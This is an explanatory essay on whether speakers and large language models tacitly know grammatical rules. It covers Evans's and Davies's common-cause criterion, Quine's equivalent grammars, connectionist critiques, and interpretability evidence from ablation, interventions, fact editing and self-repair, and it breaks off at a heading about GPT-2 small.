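# Redundant, partial and heuristic mechanisms for grammar, and whether tacit knowledge comes in degrees

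## Tacit knowledge as a shared internal cause

Tacit knowledge of language is knowledge of grammatical and semantic rules that speakers use but cannot state. An English speaker accepts "Who did you say left?" and usually balks at "Who did you say that left?", yet hardly anyone outside linguistics could state the rule that separates them. The linguist Noam Chomsky argued in the 1960s that every speaker knows the grammar of their language, and many linguists have since credited ordinary people with knowing such rules. In the 1980s the philosophers Gareth Evans and Martin Davies proposed that a speaker tacitly knows a rule when one internal state helps to cause every response that the rule covers.

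Researchers now ask the same question about large language models, which are computer programs that learn to predict the next word of a text. The question is harder to answer for these models than for Evans's and Davies's examples, because several mechanisms inside a model may together implement a single rule.

### Rules that speakers cannot state

The case for unstated rules rests mainly on the fact that people who have met only a finite amount of English can understand sentences that nobody has spoken before. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* gives the usual explanation, which is that a speaker works out the meaning of a new sentence from the meanings of its words and the way they combine, and so must already have some grasp of the rules for both.

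The rules of English might describe speakers without playing any part in what they do, just as equations of physics describe a cyclist rounding a corner, though nobody supposes the cyclist knows them. Defenders of unstated rules reply to this objection by distinguishing following a rule from merely acting in accordance with it. When a chess player follows the rule that bishops move only diagonally, the rule is among the causes of the move. If somebody who has never heard of chess pushes a bishop diagonally by chance, the rule doesn't explain the move. Crediting speakers with a rule is therefore a claim about causes. The reply explains what would have to be the case for that claim to be true of speakers, but doesn't show that it is true.

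W. V. Quine doubted that linguists had given clear content to the claim that speakers tacitly know a grammar. In *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory* (1970), he imagined two grammars of English, an old-fashioned one modelled on Latin and a streamlined one by the Danish linguist Otto Jespersen. He supposed them to be extensionally equivalent, meaning that they generate the same infinite set of sentences. Boys at one Danish school learn English from the first grammar and boys at another learn it from the second, and they all end up sounding alike. Both grammars *fit* what all the boys say, because both describe it truly. But each grammar *guides* only the boys who learned from it, because a rule guides speakers only if it helps cause what they say and, for Quine, only if they can state it. Both grammars also fit what native speakers of English say, but neither guides them.

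Chomsky's view needs something between the two, a rule that guides speakers who cannot state it. Quine granted that speakers must have some habit of building sentences in a treelike way, but he questioned the further claim that they unconsciously favour one of two equivalent grammars. Suppose that one grammar divides a sentence ABC into AB and C, while the other divides it into A and BC. The linguist could ask native speakers which division is theirs, but does not yet know how to explain the question to them. Collecting more judgements about which sentences are well formed will not help, because the same sentences are well formed under equivalent grammars. Quine allowed, though, that the preference might show in other dispositions, such as a readiness to accept some transformations or inferences and refuse others.

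### Evans's toy language

The same problem arises for theories of meaning. In the tradition of the philosopher Donald Davidson, such a theory has axioms for words and derives from them theorems that give the conditions under which whole sentences are true. Different sets of axioms can yield the same theorems. In a 1981 paper, *Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge*, Evans studied the problem in a small language. It has ten names (*a*, *b* and so on) and ten predicates (*F*, *G* and so on), and each of its hundred sentences joins one predicate to one name. "Fa" means that John is bald, "Ga" that John is happy, and "Fb" that Harry is bald.

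One theory of this language is a plain list. It has a hundred axioms, each giving the condition under which one sentence is true. For "Fa" the condition is that John is bald, for "Ga" it is that he is happy, and the other ninety-eight sentences have axioms of their own. Philosophers call this the listiform theory. A structured theory has axioms for the parts instead:

- The name *a* refers to John.
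- The predicate *F* is true of a thing if and only if that thing is bald.
- A sentence that joins a predicate to a name is true if and only if the predicate is true of whatever the name refers to.

It follows from these three axioms, in two steps, that "Fa" is true if and only if John is bald. The structured theory has one axiom for each of the ten names, one for each of the ten predicates, and the rule of combination, so it needs twenty-one axioms to derive all hundred theorems. (A variant builds the rule of combination into the predicate axioms and needs only twenty; Davies later asked whether such a small difference could matter.) The listiform and structured theories agree about every sentence, so a speaker's understanding of each of the hundred sentences can't be evidence for one theory over the other.

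Evans answered by looking at how that understanding is structured. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020), a blog post on the debate, quotes his proposal that to tacitly know a theory of meaning is to have a set of dispositions, one for each expression that has its own axiom. A speaker whose knowledge is listiform has a hundred dispositions, one per sentence, while a speaker whose knowledge is structured has one for each word, so the disposition for *a* shows itself in all ten sentences containing *a*.

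Evans used "disposition" to mean the state that underlies a pattern in behaviour. The proposal would fail if the word meant only the pattern, since anybody who understands the ten sentences containing *a* displays that pattern, however they came to understand them. The structured speaker has one state that explains all ten responses, whereas the listiform speaker has ten unconnected states that together produce the same responses.

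That difference affects how speakers learn and lose the language, even though the finished speakers agree on every sentence. A structured speaker who knows nine of the names and all the predicates, and then learns the tenth name from a sentence or two, should understand the other sentences with that name at once. A listiform speaker would have to learn them one by one. An injury that destroys the structured speaker's grasp of *a* removes their understanding of all ten sentences containing it, whereas a listiform speaker could lose "Fa" and keep "Ga". This is roughly the sort of evidence Quine demanded, because it concerns observable behaviour and goes beyond the verdicts on sentences that equivalent theories share.

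### Davies's formulation

Davies turned Evans's proposal into a general condition. An axiom is a derivational common factor of several theorems if their derivations all use it. In the structured theory, the axiom for *a* is a derivational common factor of ten theorems, and the rule of combination is a derivational common factor of all hundred. Davies required that wherever the theory has a derivational common factor, the speaker should have a causal common factor, which is a single state that figures in the causal explanation of the speaker's response to each of the corresponding sentences. Miller (1997), in *Tacit Knowledge*, a survey and defence of the idea, calls this the mirror constraint, because the causal structure in the speaker must mirror the structure of derivations in the theory.

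Let *S* be the set of sentences whose derivations use a given axiom. The constraint requires a single state that helps to cause the response to every sentence in *S*. A much weaker constraint would require only that, for each sentence in *S*, some state helps to cause the response. A listiform speaker meets the weaker constraint by having a different state for each sentence.

Davies also saw that the wrong kind of common cause could make a speaker appear to have tacit knowledge of a structured theory. He imagined a speaker who stores the meanings of the hundred sentences separately, in a ten-by-ten grid of memory cells that depend on supplies of two nutrients. When a supply fails, the speaker loses all the sentences containing a particular name or predicate. The structured theory predicts exactly this pattern of loss, even though the speaker has only a list. Davies's diagnosis was that the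 nutrient supply is not sensitive to the information in the cells, so he looked at revision as well as loss. If a speaker comes to think that *a* refers to somebody else, all ten sentences with *a* should change their meaning together. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* doubts that this solves the problem, since somebody might devise a nutrient story for revision too. The doubt is fair, but revision is still the better test because it changes what a state represents, whereas loss only removes the state.

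Philosophers also disagree about whether any of this counts as knowledge. Evans held that a belief must be able to serve many different projects. Somebody who believes that the soup contains cyanide may refuse it, warn a friend, or serve it to an enemy. But tacit grasp of an axiom shows only in speaking and understanding. Wright (1986) describes a rival position on which speakers do believe the axioms, mostly without realising it. The blog post concludes that Evans's dispositions are not knowledge of any kind, because they have no connection to the speaker's reasons. Whether a speaker meets Davies's condition doesn't depend on who is right about the word "knowledge", and the condition is what matters for language models.

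### Looking for the cause inside a transformer

Davies doubted that neural networks, which include today's language models, could satisfy his condition more than approximately. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that current models can satisfy it, and that there is preliminary evidence that some do.

Most of these models are transformers. To continue the words "The keys to the cabinet", a transformer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and an embedding layer converts each token into a list of numbers. These lists then pass through a stack of layers (Budding calls them blocks). Every layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron, which processes each position separately. Each part adds its result to the list at that position. After the last layer, the model converts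 the list at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. If the model gets the agreement right, "are" is more probable than "is".

The attention part of a layer consists of several attention heads that work in parallel. For the current position, a head gives each earlier word a weight and copies information from the words with high weights. One head might copy the information that "keys" is plural to the position of "cabinet", where the model uses it to predict the verb. The connection strengths in the heads and perceptrons are the model's parameters, which stay fixed once training ends. The numbers the model computes for a particular sentence are its activations. Evans's state has to persist between sentences, so the natural place to look for it is in a component with its fixed parameters. The component's activations are what it contributes on a given occasion.

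Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the effort to reverse-engineer the computations inside models (*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, 2025), look for such components by interfering with them. In an ablation, they remove a component's output, or replace it with something uninformative such as its average over many sentences, and see what goes wrong. In an interchange intervention, they record an activation while the model runs on a second sentence, here "The key to the cabinet", and insert it into the run on "The keys to the cabinet". If the model now prefers "is", the activation carried the subject's number.

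Ablation corresponds to Davies's evidence from loss. A component could pass this test without carrying any information about number, since removing it might spoil the verb only because it keeps other parts working, as the nutrient supply does. An interchange intervention is closer to Davies's evidence from revision, because it changes the information and leaves the mechanism working. But it can also mislead. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a reply to commentators on language models and linguistics, warns that an overly expressive interpretability method can find structure that isn't there.

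Interventions have already shown that grammatical behaviour in these models depends on particular internal states. *Understanding or Memorizing?* (2026), a study of German articles, cites work by Finlayson and colleagues from 2021 in which changes to a model's internal representations systematically changed its predictions about subject-verb agreement. So the model does more than fit a rule, in Quine's sense. But Davies's condition requires the *same* state to be at work across all the sentences that the rule covers, and these results don't establish that. Much of the existing research can't easily settle the question. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026) reviewed 140 mechanistic papers on syntax and found that most studied finished models at a global level, for example through the whole stream of information that passes between layers. A researcher who alters everything in that stream learns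 that the information is there, but can't tell whether one head put it there or five did.

### One rule, several mechanisms

The number of heads matters because training rewards a model only for predicting the next word. If two mechanisms together predict verbs well, the training task doesn't require them to merge into one. A model might therefore use any of several kinds of mechanism to make verbs agree with their subjects.

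If two attention heads each copy the subject's number to the position before the verb, and either would be enough, the mechanism is redundant. A researcher who ablates one head sees no change in the verb and may wrongly conclude that the head did nothing. If instead one head handles sentences in which the subject is next to the verb, and another handles sentences in which a long clause separates them, each mechanism is partial. Each gives the right verb only for its own share of the cases, so neither is a common factor in all the cases the rule covers.

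A heuristic mechanism uses a cue that usually goes with the right answer. A model might make the verb agree with the nearest noun, which works for "The keys are" but produces the error "The keys to the cabinet is". Budding recounts how Lapuschkin and colleagues found that a successful image classifier identified pictures of horses by a watermark. Every horse picture in the training set carried the mark, and the test pictures came from the same collection, so the shortcut had gone unnoticed. Unlike Quine's equivalent grammars, a heuristic and the rule it imitates give different answers in some cases, so a well-chosen example can expose the difference. Redundant and partial mechanisms may give the right answer every time, in which case finding them requires examining the model's internals.

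Read literally, the criterion counts against tacit knowledge in all of these cases. A model with two partial mechanisms could get every verb right and still lack tacit knowledge of agreement, because no single state is involved in producing all the verbs. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* argues that if competence required a circuit that exactly and losslessly implements a function, nobody would find it in a brain or in a large neural network. Letting any group of states count as the common factor, provided that together they cover the rule, would make the criterion too weak. The listiform speaker's ten separate states for *a* together cover every sentence that contains *a*, and Evans devised his criterion to exclude that speaker. A workable version has to admit two overlapping attention heads but still exclude the listiform speaker's separate states.

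## Davies's question whether a small difference between theories matters

Evans's criterion distinguishes a speaker who tacitly knows a list from one who tacitly knows a structured theory. Davies asked whether it could also distinguish between two structured theories that are almost the same. His 1987 paper in the journal *Mind*, "Tacit Knowledge and Semantic Theory: Can a Five per cent Difference Matter?", compares two theories of Evans's toy language, one with twenty-one axioms and one with twenty. (Authors number these theories differently, so it is safest to identify them by axiom count.) Both yield the same hundred theorems. Davies argued that the difference can matter, because a speaker who tacitly knows one theory would revise their understanding differently from a speaker who tacitly knows the other.

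### Twenty axioms or twenty-one

In the twenty-one-axiom theory, the rule for combining a name with a predicate is an axiom of its own, the predication axiom. The twenty-axiom theory has the same name axioms but no predication axiom, because each predicate axiom does that work for its own predicate. The axiom for *F* becomes:

- A sentence that joins *F* to a name is true if and only if whatever the name refers to is bald.

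Together with the axiom that *a* refers to John, this yields the theorem that "Fa" is true if and only if John is bald. The derivation uses two axioms, while the twenty-one-axiom theory needs three.

Both theories use each word's axiom to derive ten theorems, but only the twenty-one-axiom theory has an axiom that all hundred derivations use. In the twenty-axiom theory, the derivations for "Fa" and "Gb" share no axioms. So a speaker who tacitly knows the twenty-one-axiom theory must have a single state that helps to cause the responses to all hundred sentences, while a speaker who tacitly knows the twenty-axiom theory needs no such state.

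Evans had not kept the two theories apart. His structured theory had twenty-one axioms, but he required only twenty states in the speaker, one for each word. Wright (1986), in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*, traced the mismatch to Evans's definition of the dispositions. On that definition, a speaker who tacitly knows the axiom for *F*, which means "bald", is disposed to judge, on hearing *F* joined to a name they understand, that the sentence is true if and only if the bearer of the name is bald. A speaker with such a disposition for every predicate already understands what joining a predicate to a name does, so a twenty-first disposition would have nothing to explain. Yet without its predication axiom, the theory yields no theorems about sentences. Wright concluded that Evans had not given a satisfactory account of what the axioms describe.

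Davies's condition suggests a simpler diagnosis, that a speaker who has only Evans's twenty dispositions tacitly knows the twenty-axiom theory, because those dispositions match its axioms. To know the other theory, a speaker needs an extra state, and it is hard to say what would show that this state exists.

### Acquired together, lost together, revised together

The evidence that Evans used against the list mostly doesn't distinguish these two theories. Both predict that a speaker who learns a new name will at once understand it with every familiar predicate, and that an injury to the state for *F* will take away the speaker's understanding of ten sentences.

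A difference in learning appears only if the learner can show some grasp of the words outside sentences. A learner might point to John on hearing *a*, pick out the bald people on hearing *F*, and so on for the other words, without realising that putting two words together makes a statement. Suppose somebody then explains "Fa". If the learner is acquiring the twenty-one-axiom theory, the explanation supplies the only missing axiom, the one for predication, and the learner should understand all hundred sentences at once. If the learner is acquiring the twenty-axiom theory, the explanation supplies only the axiom for *F*, and the ninety sentences without *F* remain obscure.

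Loss is weaker evidence. An injury to the extra state should remove all hundred sentences while leaving the pointing and sorting intact, but other injuries might do the same, such as one that prevents the speaker from holding two words in mind. Any state that every response depends on would pass this test, so the test can't show that the shared state has anything to do with predication.

The way speakers revise their understanding of a sentence distinguishes the two theories better. Suppose a speaker takes "Fa" to mean that John is bald, and then finds that everybody else still assents to it after John has grown his hair back. The speaker might decide that *a* refers to some other man, who is bald, or that *F* means "used to be bald". Either theory allows both of these changes, and each change affects ten sentences. But a speaker with a separate predication rule can also revise the rule,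 so that a sentence is true if and only if the predicate *used to be* true of whatever the name refers to. "Gb" then means that Harry used to be happy, although the speaker has heard nothing new about Harry or happiness. A speaker who knows the twenty-axiom theory can't make this change in one step, because each predicate axiom contains its own version of the rule.

| What the speaker comes to think | Twenty-axiom theory | Twenty-one-axiom theory |
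|---|---|---|
| *a* refers to somebody else | One revision, ten sentences | One revision, ten sentences |
| *F* means "used to be bald" | One revision, ten sentences | One revision, ten sentences |
| Every sentence is about the past | Ten revisions, ten sentences each | One revision, a hundred sentences |

If evidence about *F* alone changes how a speaker interprets all hundred sentences, we have good reason to credit the speaker with a separate rule. If only ten sentences change, the result is less clear, since a speaker with the separate rule may have attributed the change to *F* instead. A speaker without the rule might also reach the general conclusion by deliberate reasoning, after noticing that *F* and *G* both turned out to concern the past. The tester would therefore want to see the change spread before the speaker gets any evidence about a second predicate, and without deliberate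 reasoning.

Even a clear result would leave open what form the shared state takes. In *Simulation vs. Theory Theory*, a commentary on a later paper by Davies about how people predict one another's thoughts, the philosopher Jane Heal (1994) imagines a person who predicts other people's heart rates by unconsciously running experiments on a heart inside their own body. Asked about somebody who has climbed three flights of stairs, the person gives whatever answer the inner heart produces. The heart's size, layout and muscle resilience each affect a whole class of answers, so changing one of these features would alter that class and leave the others unchanged. Heal argues that, by Davies's condition, this person has a tacit theory of hearts. No part of the inner heart resembles a written axiom, and a speaker could likewise pass the revision test for predication without storing any statement of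 the rule.

### Wright's objections and the replies

Wright agreed that evidence about learning and loss would be highly significant, but he denied that it gave a reason to prefer a structured theory of meaning to the hundred-axiom list. A theorist could keep the list and add causal hypotheses that don't mention meaning, for example that a single neural state is involved in the speaker's competence with every sentence containing *a*. Twenty hypotheses of this kind would describe one of Davies's two speakers. Adding a twenty-first, about a state involved in all the sentences, would describe the other. So Wright's objection allows that the two speakers differ, but disputes whether they differ in the theory of meaning they know.

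According to *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?*, Miller defends the structured theories by replying that any theory that has to deliver the right meanings counts as a theory of meaning, whatever its axioms are about. That may settle whether they qualify, but revision gives a stronger reason to want the axioms. The list with its added hypotheses implies that all hundred sentences will change together when the shared state changes, but not what they will then mean. A theorist can use the revised predication axiom to derive a hundred new theorems that give those meanings, including the one about Harry's former happiness.

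Wright also complained that Evans's definitions are circular. Evans explained tacit knowledge of a name by what a speaker would do given tacit knowledge of the predicates, and tacit knowledge of a predicate by what the speaker would do given tacit knowledge of the names. Wright granted that this reflects how people ordinarily think about understanding a word, but he wanted a description of a disposition to specify when it will show itself without relying on the thing it defines. The complaint bears on small differences between theories because nobody can tell twenty dispositions from twenty-one without some way of identifying each one. Davies's condition avoids the circularity because it refers only to the derivations in the theory, the speaker's responses to whole sentences, and the causes of those responses.

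Evans held that a satisfactory neurophysiological account would decide between the theories. Wright replied that scientists would need the evidence from learning and loss to decide which neurophysiological account to accept, and that it was unclear when two neural states count as one. This seems right, and it doesn't make the difference between the theories any less real. But it means that a brain scan showing one active region, or two, would not by itself reveal how many rules a speaker has.

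Wright's own proposal starts with the example of homing pigeons. A theorist first works out, without experiments, a programme that would get a bird home from an unfamiliar place using only what a pigeon can sense. Scientists then investigate how real pigeons embody the programme. A theory of meaning would be such a programme for understanding sentences, and Wright saw no general reason why its axioms should correspond one to one with states of the brain. If they need not correspond in this way, a twenty-axiom programme and a twenty-one-axiom programme might describe the same speaker equally well.

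The weak point in this proposal, as Wright acknowledged, is the word "embody", which he thought urgently needed clarification. Miller argues that the proposal presupposes the account Evans and Davies gave, and he has a good case where fine differences are concerned. Anyone who claims that a pigeon embodies one programme, and not another that would send it along the same routes, has to explain what makes the claim true. The pattern of shared causes is the obvious candidate. A theorist who refuses to use it needs some other way to choose between the programmes, or must accept that no fact settles which one the pigeon embodies.

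### A small difference in structure and an imperfect fit

The "five per cent" in Davies's title is the difference between a theory with twenty axioms and one with twenty-one. His two speakers both understand all hundred sentences perfectly, and each has exactly the states that one of the theories requires. He wasn't asking how many mistakes a speaker can make, or how many exceptions a mechanism can have, before tacit knowledge disappears.

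A speaker might instead have a predication state that works for ninety-five sentences and have memorised the other five separately, as English speakers memorise idioms. This speaker also departs from the twenty-one-axiom theory by five per cent, but in coverage, meaning the share of a rule's cases that a given mechanism handles. Davies's argument gives no reason to ignore this shortfall. If anything, his argument makes the criterion look stricter, since adding or removing one state is enough to change which theory a speaker knows. A measure of how closely an imperfect speaker fits a theory needs a separate argument.

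### From predication to displaced phrases

Grammar has a close counterpart to Davies's pair of theories. In "What did the lion eat?", "what" comes first, but a listener understands it as the object of "eat", which usually follows the verb. Linguists mark the empty object position as a gap, "What did the lion eat __?", and call the link between the displaced phrase and the gap a filler-gap dependency. Relative clauses contain the same kind of link, as in "the goat that the lion ate __".

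One grammar might have a single rule for this link, used in both questions and relative clauses. Another might have two versions of the rule, one for each construction, with nothing shared between them. Under either grammar, "What did the lion eat the zebra?" is ill formed because it has no gap for "what", and "the goat that the lion ate the zebra" is ill formed too. Like Quine's two grammars of English, these agree about every sentence, so we can't use speakers' judgments to choose between them. As with predication, the difference is whether a single state is involved in both constructions.

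Learning could provide some evidence. If a child who has met gaps only in questions handles them in relative clauses as soon as she recognises a relative clause, she probably has one rule. A delay wouldn't show that she has two, because she also has to learn what relative clauses look like. Even quick progress might reveal little about how she speaks as an adult. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares knowledge used in learning a language to training wheels, which a cyclist later discards, and a child might similarly use one rule to build two mechanisms and then stop using it.

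Seeing how speakers revise their grammar tests their present state more directly. Suppose an adult moves somewhere with a dialect in which a pronoun fills the gap, so that people ask "What did the lion eat it?" At first the newcomer hears this only in questions. If they have a single rule for questions and relative clauses, and revise it, they should also start to expect "the goat that the lion ate it". If they have two rules, their relative clauses should stay the same. The caveats from the toy language apply here too, since a newcomer with one rule might treat the pronoun as a quirk of questions, and a newcomer with two might extend it by analogy. Researchers can run a similar test on a language model by retraining it on one construction and testing it on the other.

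Sometimes no evidence could decide between two grammars. Suppose a linguist divides the single rule into two axioms, one about the displaced phrase and one about the gap, and every derivation that uses one also uses the other, so both cover the same sentences. One state can be the causal common factor for both axioms, so any speaker who satisfies Davies's condition for the undivided grammar also satisfies it for the divided one. No pattern of learning, loss or revision favours either grammar, and choosing between them is a matter of notation. Dividing the rule into one for questions and one for relative clauses is different, because each then covers its own set of sentences.

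Cases are harder when the kinds of evidence disagree. A speaker might have separate mechanisms for questions and relative clauses that both take their settings from a common source whenever the speaker learns something new. An injury could then destroy one mechanism and spare the other, as the grammar with two rules predicts. But the pronoun from the new dialect would spread from questions to relative clauses, as the grammar with one rule predicts. Neither grammar would mirror this speaker exactly, and more evidence of either kind wouldn't change that.

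## Attributions that are only approximately true

Davies argued in papers published in 1989 and 1990 that it is at best approximately true to say that connectionist networks, the forerunners of today's language models, tacitly know a structured theory. His doubt was about the internal states that produce the networks' answers, not the answers themselves.

A connectionist network consists of many simple units joined by connections. In the standard description, from Smolensky's *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988), each unit has a numerical activation and each connection has a strength, or weight. The influence of one unit on another is the first unit's activation multiplied by the weight between them. The weights encode the network's knowledge. In a distributed network, a pattern of activation over many units represents each word, and the same units take part in the patterns for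 other words.

### Davies's argument about networks

Budding reconstructs the argument from the 1990 paper. With its steps spelled out, and applied to the predicate *F* of Evans's toy language, it runs as follows:

1. A system tacitly knows the axiom for *F* only if one state helps to cause its responses to all the sentences containing *F*.
2. One state can do this only if those sentences, as the system takes them in, have a physical property in common that brings the state into play.
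3. In a distributed network, the pattern for a word changes with the words around it.
4. So the sentences containing *F* have no such property in common.
5. So no single state helps to cause all the responses, and the network doesn't strictly know the axiom.

Davies called the property in the second premise syntactic in a non-grammatical sense. A key's shape is syntactic in this sense because it is the physical feature that makes the lock turn. The third premise draws on Smolensky, who held that a network's pattern for "coffee" in "a cup of coffee" differs from its pattern in "drinking coffee". Davies accepted that the weights used in such cases overlap considerably, so he called the attribution approximately correct rather than false.

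A small invented network shows how this can happen even when every answer is right. Eight units help represent *F*, and four of them are active in any one sentence. Each has a connection of weight 0.25 to the output for "bald", so the four together give it full support (4 × 0.25 = 1). "Fa" activates units 1 to 4, "Fb" units 2 to 5, and so on up to "Fe", which activates units 5 to 8. "Fa" and "Fb" share three units, but "Fa" and "Fe" share none, so no connection is used in all five sentences.

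Suppose we retrain the network on "Fa" alone until its support for "bald" in that sentence has halved. The usual learning procedures change only the connections from active units, so the weights from units 1 to 4 drop to 0.125 and the others stay the same. The table compares the result with what would happen in a speaker who has one state for *F* and in a listiform speaker.

| Sentence | Active units | Support for "bald" in the network | With one shared state | With a list |
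|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Fa" | 1–4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "Fb" | 2–5 | 0.625 | 0.5 | 1 |
| "Fc" | 3–6 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1 |
| "Fd" | 4–7 | 0.875 | 0.5 | 1 |
| "Fe" | 5–8 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

The change spreads, as the structured theory predicts, but it is weaker in patterns further from the retrained one. The prediction is roughly right for "Fb" and wrong for "Fe". Counting all eight units as a single state would restore a common factor, but the listiform speaker would then qualify as having one too.

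The weak point of the argument is the step from the third premise to the fourth, because two patterns can differ as wholes and still share a part. If the invented network had two further units that were active for *F* in every sentence, their connections would be at work in all five sentences, and the network might satisfy Davies's condition after all. Experiments are needed to find out whether trained networks contain constant parts like these, since patterns that vary with context could still share them.

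### Newtonian rules and rogue rules

Smolensky accepted the loose fit and built it into a theory of the mind. He distinguished a conceptual level, at which a theorist describes thinking in terms of symbols and rules, from a subconceptual level of units and numbers. Fetching an item from memory is a single step at the conceptual level but may consist of many small numerical operations at the subconceptual level. Each connection between units works as a soft constraint. A positive weight between two units favours activity in the second when the first is active, but other connections can outweigh it, whereas a hard rule cannot be overridden. Smolensky proposed that a system satisfying many soft constraints at once can have a competence that hard rules describe, although its behaviour will typically depart from them.

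He compared the relation between the two levels to that between classical and quantum mechanics. Newton's laws give excellent results for a falling brick even though no brick obeys them exactly, and quantum mechanics explains where they will fail. By the analogy, grammatical rules are also strictly false of speakers. Something in a speaker could still correspond to them, because a false theory can be nearly right about things that exist.

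Davies and Smolensky were, however, talking about different approximations. For Smolensky, behaviour only approximately follows the rules. Davies's approximation concerns the causes of behaviour, and it can apply even when behaviour fits the rules exactly, as in the invented network before retraining. Conversely, a network might have a single clean state for *F* whose effect is sometimes swamped by noise. Its behaviour would fit the rule only approximately, but it would tacitly know the rule in Davies's full sense.

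Clark (1990), in *Connectionism, competence, and explanation*, drew a related contrast. A competence theory describes the abstract structure of a solution to a problem and leaves open which procedure carries it out. Classical cognitive science expected the procedure to depend on explicit or tacit knowledge of the theory. On Smolensky's account, which Clark called "Newtonian", the theory describes an idealised subset of what a network does, and the network's behaviour is not explained by knowledge of the theory. On the "rogue" account, there are two systems, or two aspects of one system, and one of them does embody the theory.

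The two accounts explain errors differently, such as when a model that usually makes verbs agree with their subjects sometimes produces "The keys to the cabinet is". On a Newtonian account, the same process produces both the error and the correct answers, but the constraints add up differently. On a rogue account, one part of the model reliably carries the subject's number to the verb, but another part, which favours agreement with the nearest noun, sometimes overrides it.

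Ablation could help decide between the Newtonian and rogue accounts. If researchers can silence some components and leave a model that follows the rule without exception, the rogue account is right about that model. If errors persist whatever they remove, the Newtonian account becomes more likely, although they may have failed to find the right components. On the rogue account, the attribution of tacit knowledge is exactly true of one part of the model, and the errors come from another part. The same goes for a speaker who has a predication rule for ninety-five sentences and has memorised five. A single model could be Newtonian about one rule and rogue about another.

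### Networks and look-up tables

The philosopher Jürgen Schröder pointed out in 1998 that a distributed network fails Davies's condition, and so does a look-up table, which stores every answer under its own entry as the listiform speaker does. This is awkward because the two behave quite differently when something changes. Retraining on "Fa" altered four of the five sentences in the invented network, but would have altered only one in a table.

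Schröder proposed to amend the condition so that it distinguishes networks from tables. He connected this amendment with the idea that one physical structure can underlie several dispositions. For example, the free electrons in a copper wire make it conduct both heat and electricity, and we don't expect to find a separate part of the wire for each. Similarly, one set of weights might underlie a network's handling of both *F* and *G*.

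This suits distributed networks, whose weights serve many words at once. But the idea needs a limit, or a complete look-up table would also count as one structure. A sensible limit would be to count something as one structure only if its parts can't be separated. Deleting one entry from a table leaves the others working as before, while changing a weight in the invented network usually affects several sentences.

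The amendment also has a drawback. If one set of weights underlies every response, we can't distinguish a speaker with twenty axioms from one with twenty-one by counting structures. The difference would have to show in which responses change together. Schröder went further and allowed that implicit rules might be psychologically real without being causes in their own right. That gives up Evans and Davies's answer to Quine, which relied on causes to choose between equivalent grammars.

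### Nearness instead of identity

Budding keeps the demand for a common cause but relaxes the second premise of Davies's argument. On this view, the inputs that a rule covers needn't share an identical property. The model need only place inputs with similar meanings close together in the space of possible activations, so that the same mechanism handles them. Budding attributes this to the embedding layer, which gives similar lists of numbers to words with similar meanings.

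Shea (2003), in *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content*, had made a related proposal about simpler networks. He treated clusters of activation patterns as the network's syntax and required that any such description match causal processes in the mechanism. He acknowledged that his account doesn't make these systems fully compositional, meaning that they needn't build the content of a whole from the contents of its parts. This seriously limits any extension of the idea to grammar, which is about how the parts of a sentence combine.

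Budding concedes more to Davies than is necessary for transformers. A transformer's embedding layer gives a token the same list of numbers in every sentence, and context changes that list only in later layers. So when a word is a single token, all sentences containing it share an identical property at the embedding layer. The weaker condition is needed in later layers, and for paraphrases that use different words.

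For evidence of a common cause, Budding relies on experiments that Meng and colleagues published in 2022 on an early language model, GPT-J. To find where the model stores a fact, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, they corrupted its activations until it no longer answered "Paris", then restored the original activations piece by piece until the answer came back. The multilayer perceptrons in the middle layers turned out to be important. They suggested that these work like pairs of keys and values, in which the key is a pattern for "Eiffel Tower" and the value is what the model associates with it. They then replaced one pair so that the model placed the Tower in Rome, and tested the edited model on other wordings and on unrelated facts.

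The edit usually carried over to paraphrases and mostly left unrelated facts unchanged. Budding concludes that the perceptron functions as "a kind of causal common factor". The words "a kind of" are needed because a fully systematic model would score 100 per cent on both tests, and this one didn't. Budding suggests that some edits may have missed the common factor, or that such factors may not be sharply bounded in networks whose units each take part in many computations.

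These experiments concern stored facts, and it isn't obvious that nearness can play the same role for grammar. Sentences about the Eiffel Tower resemble one another because they share a topic. Subject-verb agreement covers "keys", "professors" and "glaciers", which have little in common except being plural, and a model may well place "keys" nearer to "key" than to "glaciers". The relevant inputs would have to be near one another with respect to grammatical number, whatever else differs. That condition comes close to requiring a property that all plural subjects share, which is what Davies asked for.

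### Whether a list could pass

Nearness by itself doesn't exclude a memorised list. A model could store a million sentences with their answers and handle a new sentence by copying the answer of the nearest stored one. Similar sentences would lie close together in such a list, and the model would cope well with paraphrases. Budding can reject this model only by still requiring a common cause, and the evidence for a common cause comes from editing.

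Editing is a weaker test for a common cause than it seems, because a change can carry over to other wordings even when the model has stored no common cause behind them. If researchers change one stored entry in the imaginary model so that "The Eiffel Tower is located in" leads to "Rome", every new paraphrase whose nearest stored neighbour is that entry will also lead to "Rome". A better test would use sentences that probably appeared often in training and that the model could have memorised separately. If the model stored them as a list, they would still lead to "Paris" after the edit.

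An edit may also create the common factor it appears to reveal. A note taped to a filing cabinet that reads "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" changes the answer to every question about the Tower, even if the cabinet holds a separate card for each question. This is a real worry because, as Budding reports, Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that edits at other places in the model worked about as well as edits at the places tracing had picked out. Budding takes this as a warning that tracing may not locate common factors reliably. It also means that a successful edit is poor evidence that the fact was stored where the edit was made, or stored only once. Interchange interventions are safer in this respect because they insert only activations the model has produced.

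So the weaker condition still excludes a list in principle, but the editing results rule out only a crude list that can't handle new wordings. Editing can also make a shared cause look like a list. Budding notes that several layers of a network often do similar work, in which case tracing may find only part of the common factor. If two layers each hold the Tower's location and researchers edit only one, the model may still answer "Paris" to many questions. That result could mean that the model has a list, or that it has two copies of the shared cause.

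## Backup components and self-repair in language models

In 2022, researchers found attention heads in a language model that contributed little to one task until the heads that normally handled it were removed, and then took over much of the task. They called these backup heads. Later studies found that removing a component often harms a model's performance less than expected, because other components change what they do and partly restore the output, an effect called self-repair. This complicates the evidence from loss that Evans relied on, since destroying the state that normally produces a response may leave the response almost unchanged.

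### How GPT-2 small arrives at "Mary"

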